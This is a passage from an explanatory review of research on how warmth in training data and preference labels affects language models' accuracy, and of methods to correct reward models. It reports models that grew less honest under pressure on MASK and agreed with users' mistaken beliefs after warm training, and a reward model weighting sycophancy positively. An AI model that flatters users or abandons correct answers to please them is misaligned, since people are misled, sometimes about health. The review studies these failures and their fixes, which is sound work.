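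However, the warm rewrites changed more than sympathy, because Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write like the user's closest friend, validate feelings, and offer reassurance and encouragement. Reassurance in particular is hard to add without changing the claims in a response. They checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. If some of the others softened a correction, the models may have learned to do the same.

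The researchers offer two possible reasons for the trade-off. Models may have learned it from human text, since kindness and honesty often conflict in human conversation. Or raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness when the original models were trained. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

If the finding holds, labels that reward warmth could lead a model to make more errors even if no rater chose a wrong answer. But preference training also rewards accuracy whenever raters notice it, which should prevent some of these errors. Training on warm rewrites has no such correction, so the 7.43 points are not an estimate of the effect preference labels would have.

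### Is the warmth to blame, or the training?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, published in October 2026, argues that much of the damage comes from the conversations used for training. Its authors trained three models of about eight billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public source. One version kept the original responses, one used the warm style from Ibrahim and colleagues' study, and one adapted the tone to the subject. The table averages the published scores over the three models:

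| Test | Before training | Original responses | Warm | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |

On the first three tests, training on the original responses lowered accuracy about as much as training on warm ones, so warmth can't explain the drop, at least for these models. The researchers attribute it to a mismatch between long, varied conversations and short factual questions.

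That doesn't settle the matter for larger models. Ibrahim and colleagues had already controlled for the effect of the conversations by training models on cold rewrites, and those models mostly kept their accuracy. They were Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, all much larger than the models in the reply, and were trained on about a tenth as many conversations. Small models may be easier to damage with any extra training. The controls also differed, since the cold rewrites were written by GPT-4o, while the reply used ChatGPT's original answers, which may have been worse.

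The reply's sycophancy test also provides little evidence on whether warmth makes models agree with mistakes. In the test, a model reads a user's profile and opinions, then chooses an answer to a question about philosophy, politics or language research. Before any extra training, the three models already agreed with the user 94% to 96% of the time, so warmth could hardly increase their agreement. Many of the questions also have no correct answer, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues measured agreement with false beliefs.

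Some of the reply's own results suggest that warmth can do harm. The researchers also gave models standing instructions to be warm, without further training and therefore without mismatched conversations. With the instructions from Ibrahim and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 55% to 43% on MedQA and from 43% to 22% on a test of medical reasoning. GPT-4o mini's TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. But Llama's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, and GPT-4o mini became more honest on MASK, so the harm depended on the model and the task.

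As an alternative, the researchers propose teaching a model when to be warm. They built a second training set of 4,803 examples, mostly from the kinds of task they would test. About 40% of the responses were direct, mainly for mathematics, logic and law. Another 15% firmly corrected users' mistakes, 29% used a professional tone for medicine and safety, and only the 17% about emotional support were warm. For comparison, they made a version in which every response was warm.

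Uniform warmth did surprisingly little harm to factual accuracy in this experiment. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, the warm models scored within two points of the originals and at least as well as the adaptive models. This is the reply's best evidence that a warm model can stay accurate. However, the training set included medical exam questions from the same source as the MedQA test, and practice on those questions could have hidden a loss in accuracy. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on unmodified responses this time.

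Honesty under pressure was a different matter. MASK tests whether a model will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe, and whether that belief is true:

| Model | Before training | All warm | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models became less honest after uniformly warm training, and all three did better with the adaptive version. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but Llama's 23-point fall is unlikely to be. Llama also sided with users' opinions less often with the adaptive version, though it still did so about 90% of the time. Firm corrections in the training data may explain these gains better than the reduced warmth does.

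A small experiment in the reply's appendix comes closest to preference training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with a reward based mainly on an LLM judge's scores for empathy, plus smaller terms for length and general quality. After 500 steps, the model's score for empathy in counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Scores on MedQA and TruthfulQA barely changed, but TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and MASK from 26% to 20%.

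The reward's quality term included accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against, much like a rater who doesn't look things up. The drop on MASK was only seven or eight questions, and the researchers trained one model once. The TriviaQA result is based on 500 questions, but that test requires an exact match, so a model that had only become chattier could lose points for correct answers.

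## Can the influence of tone be removed after labels are collected?

The influence of tone can be partly removed after labels are collected. Developers can adjust a ranking, retrain a reward model, edit its weights, or replace it with a reward built from named criteria. Researchers have tested only the first of these on affective tone. Research on the others has mostly dealt with length, formatting and sycophancy. Any of these corrections can also remove something that people had good reason to prefer, because kind answers are often good answers too.

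### Adding tone to the ranking formula

Arena's sentiment control adds tone to the ranking formula as a feature, as Arena also does with length and formatting, and then ranks models by their strength terms alone, which leaves out the estimated effect of tone. Prolific's taste board similarly removes the estimated benefit of flattery. Neither method changes the labels, so tone still influences any model that a developer trains on the votes.

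The correction goes wrong when tone and quality vary together. Suppose a model's warmer responses are also its better ones. Let $Q$ be the model's average quality, $\bar z$ its average warmth and $z$ the warmth of one response. If each unit of warmth is worth $\tau$ to voters in itself and comes with $\delta$ of extra quality, the response's appeal is

$$Q + \delta(z - \bar z) + \tau z = (Q - \delta \bar z) + (\tau + \delta)\,z$$

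Because the regression has no measure of quality, it estimates the coefficient on tone as $\tau + \delta$ and the model's strength as $Q - \delta \bar z$. It therefore attributes some of the effect of quality to tone, and it underestimates the strength of the warmest models the most.

For example, take two equally good models, one of which is a unit warmer on average, and let $\tau$ be 0.05 and $\delta$ be 0.15 (both invented). Before the correction, the warmer model would win 51% of their contests. After it, the ranking would imply a win rate of only 46%. The correct rate is 50%, so the correction replaces a small error with a larger one. If the warmer responses were worse, $\delta$ would be negative and the correction would overrate the warmer model instead.

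Adding a good measure of quality to the regression would solve this, but LLM judges are poor at assessing correctness. Without an independent measure of quality, we can't tell from the changes in rank whether sentiment control made the leaderboard more accurate.

### Counterfactual pairs in training

A second approach trains the reward model on new examples. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected Skywork preference pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to exaggerate that feature, paired the rewrite with the original chosen response, and labeled the chosen response as better. To keep the training data from becoming too unusual, they mixed these pairs with ordinary examples from Arena and trained the existing reward models further.

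On average, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs, but the features differed a lot:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the two increases as overcorrection, because the original reward models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did.

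The design of the pairs makes overcorrection likely. The exaggerated response always loses, so the reward model learns to penalize the feature, when the aim was usually for the model to ignore it. To train the model to ignore warmth, a developer would need pairs in both directions. In some, a plain, correct answer about the changing mole would beat a warm, wrong one, and in others, a warm, correct answer would beat a plain, wrong one. Across such a set, only correctness would predict which response won.

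This study didn't test warmth separately. Its sycophantic rewrites combined praise with agreement, so a reward model trained against them could learn to penalize either one.

### Editing the reward model's weights

Retraining takes new data and computing time. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lighter method that leaves almost all of the reward model unchanged. A reward model converts a response into a long list of numbers, $h$, then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. BiasReducer changes only those weights, $w$.

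The first step is to find each feature within $h$. The researchers trained a small network on about 54,000 preference pairs, with a separate output for each feature, such as length or confidence. They used measurements such as word counts to learn how each feature varies in ordinary responses, and deliberate rewrites to learn which direction meant more of it. An additional output captured side effects common to all rewriting.

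Next, BiasReducer calculates the direction $C$ in which $h$ tends to move as a feature increases, and removes some of the weight that points that way:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, the new score has no linear correlation with the network's measure of the feature in the original data. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, half of the dependence remains. For each feature, the researchers chose the $\lambda$ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference labels by more than two percentage points.

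The last step is to choose which edits to use on a new set of responses. BiasReducer ranks the features by how strongly the scores depend on them and by how much each edit would change the scores. This requires no new preference labels. The version that combines up to four edits gave these results, averaged over five reward models:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard (the better response has the plainer style) | 52.5% | 60.8% |
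| Arena-StyleConflict (voters chose the shorter response) | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench (various superficial features) | 67.0% | 73.9% |

A reward model that penalized long, heavily formatted answers would do very well on the first two tests, because the plainer or shorter response is always the right choice. Some edits do overcorrect, including a length edit with a $\lambda$ of 1.5, which by itself turns a preference for length into a preference for brevity half as strong. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against overcorrection, because ordinary preference data contains many pairs in which the longer response won.

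Liu and colleagues also used one edited reward model to train two small language models, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge their responses to 100 new prompts. Training with the edited reward model produced fewer sycophantic responses than training with the unedited one, both for Qwen3-4B (4% instead of 8%) and for Llama 3.2 3B (3% instead of 11%), with no real loss of quality. The difference for Qwen3-4B is only four responses.

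BiasReducer covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It does not cover warmth. JudgeBiasBench has a section on sentiment, but the paper reports only an average that includes it. The results for sycophancy suggest that an edit for warmth wouldn't help every reward model. Applying the sycophancy edit everywhere raised one model's accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard by 11 points but slightly lowered another's accuracy on all three tests.

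An edit for warmth would also have the problem that affects rankings. If the warm responses in the original data were more thorough, the direction $C$ would partly represent thoroughness, and the edit would remove some thoroughness along with the warmth.

### Rewards built from named criteria

An ordinary reward model produces a single number, so nobody can tell how much of it came from kindness. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from separate, named criteria. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty or gives excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

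To find starting weights, the researchers had a language model rank several responses to each prompt according to the same document. They then used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to choose the weights that best reproduced the rankings. The preferences therefore came from AI models, not human raters. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each provided their own scores and rankings.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, even though the document discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A positive weight like Gemma's would be hard to notice in an ordinary reward model, but here a developer can see it and change it. The researchers tried adding a penalty, and also tried a constraint that stops any undesirable behaviour from having a positive weight. The constraint gave similar results overall.

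In a test of the penalty, each model was trained on the responses that the new reward favoured, then asked to rate a piece of writing out of five. The user said they liked the piece in one version of the request and disliked it in the other. Larger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also shrank for written arguments, even though the training examples were poems and mathematical solutions. The penalty also applied when a model moved away from the user's opinion to seem independent, so a model couldn't do well by contradicting everyone.

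Gaebler and colleagues deliberately left tone out of this measure. Their first version of the sycophancy criterion counted praise, but they worried that penalising praise would discourage it even when it was deserved. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the request, obtains a new response, and checks whether the verdict has changed. They instruct the grader to ignore differences in tone and warmth. This is a sensible way to penalise sycophancy without penalising kindness, but they don't report whether the trained models' responses stayed kind.

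Leaving a feature out of the criteria can also limit what a reward model learns from biased labels. In another experiment, the researchers altered labels on job recommendations so that they increasingly favoured gender stereotypes. Language models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the criteria hardly changed. The criteria could capture whether someone's gender had affected a recommendation, but not which gender benefited.

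By analogy, a preference for warmth would have fewer ways to enter a reward that has no criterion for warmth. It could still enter through related criteria, or through a halo effect in the grader's scores. A developer who wanted some warmth would have to add a criterion for it and decide how much weight to give it.

### Reweighting the labels

A developer can also keep every label but make some count more than others during training by multiplying each pair's loss by a weight. A pair with a weight of 2 counts as if it appeared twice. Gaebler and colleagues mention reweighting as a common remedy for biased labels, though they didn't try it.

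To stop a reward model from learning to agree with users' mistakes, a developer could reweight only the pairs in which the user's claim is wrong and just one response agrees with it. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit of HH-RLHF, the agreeing response won about 58 of every 100 such pairs and lost 42. Weighting each of its wins by 0.86 and each loss by 1.19 brings both totals to about 50, so the weighted labels no longer favour agreeing with the mistake.

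An even split only trains the reward model to score the two responses equally, but most developers would want it to score the correction higher. With weights of 0.34 and 1.90, 80% of the weighted labels would favour the correction. Pairs in which the user was right keep their original weight, so the model still learns to reward agreement with valid claims.

Reweighting by agreement requires someone to label the user's claims accurately before training, since a grader that marks too many claims as wrong would discourage agreement with users who are right. The reward model must then distinguish valid claims from invalid ones by itself, because it won't receive those labels when it scores new responses. If it can't tell whether a changing mole is dangerous, it will only learn to score agreement slightly lower in general. Reweighting also doesn't correct for tone, so the labels could still favour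 a warm response over a plain one that disagrees with the user just as much.

### Should tone count for nothing?

A correction that reduced the effect of warmth to zero would discard some preferences that nearly everyone shares. Suppose someone writes that their father died last week and asks for a few comforting words. One response is gentle and the other reads like a leaflet, and neither contains a mistake. The gentle one is better because of its tone, since the person asked for comfort, but a reward model trained with this correction would score the two equally.

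The same objection applies to disagreement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* reports a preregistered experiment in which 200 people compared replies to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong. They compared original replies with rewrites that showed more willingness to engage with the user's point of view, for instance by acknowledging it before disagreeing. Every reply, original or rewritten, said the user was in the wrong.

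People rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. They rated the rewrites of chatbot replies only 0.13 points higher, although the rewriting changed the manner of both by a similar amount. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to preference labels. A language model rewrote the human comments and may also have improved the writing, whereas each chatbot rewrote its own reply. The original human comments may also have been much harsher than the chatbots' originals.

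The overall pattern held among people who thought the Reddit user was in the wrong, so sympathy with the user doesn't explain it. Participants also thought the user would be more likely to listen to the receptive version. If they were right, the tone makes the advice more useful as well as more pleasant, but the experiment didn't measure how the Reddit users responded.

When researchers rewrote Reddit comments to be more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the comments scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy. A developer who used those measures to decide which preference labels to remove would therefore penalise tactful disagreement.

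### Correcting only the conflicts

One reply to the objection is that a correction doesn't have to apply everywhere. Tone does harm when it makes a worse answer win, so a developer could leave the other labels alone:

| Which response is more accurate? | What to do with the label |
|---|---|
| The warmer one | Keep it |
| Neither | Keep it, so that a taste for warmth still counts |
| The plainer one | Make the plainer response win, or give the label more weight if it already does |
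| Nobody can tell | Ask an expert or leave the pair out |

The pairs in the first row, in which the warm answer is also the accurate one, matter for training as well as for fairness. If the reward model were trained only on pairs in which the warm answer is less accurate, the warm answer would always lose, and the model could learn to score cold answers higher.

Besides the original preference label, this scheme needs a label for which response is warmer and another for which is more accurate. The accuracy label has to come from someone who can check the facts, ideally without seeing the sympathetic wording.

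It also takes a lot of work. Suppose that in a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 pairs, the responses differ in warmth in 40,000. In 12,000 of those, they also differ in accuracy, and the plainer response is more accurate in 6,000 of the 12,000. The developer would have to check the accuracy of all 40,000 pairs to find the 6,000 labels they want to correct.

An LLM judge would be cheaper, but the one that Findeis and colleagues tested agreed with people about which response was more correct only 64% of the time. At that rate, even if it were given only the 12,000 pairs that differed in accuracy, it would find 3,840 of the real conflicts and wrongly flag 2,160 pairs in which the warm response was right, so more than a third of the corrections would make the labels worse. A developer might do better to pay experts to check medical, legal and financial questions first, since errors there do the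 most harm.

For comforting claims, annotators need to record what the user might do as a result of the claim, as well as whether anyone can support it. A strict accuracy check would reject both "he knew how much you loved him" and "this is nothing to be afraid of", because no chatbot can verify either. Most people would want to keep the first, because believing it is unlikely to harm a grieving person. But someone who believes the second about a mole may put off seeing a doctor.
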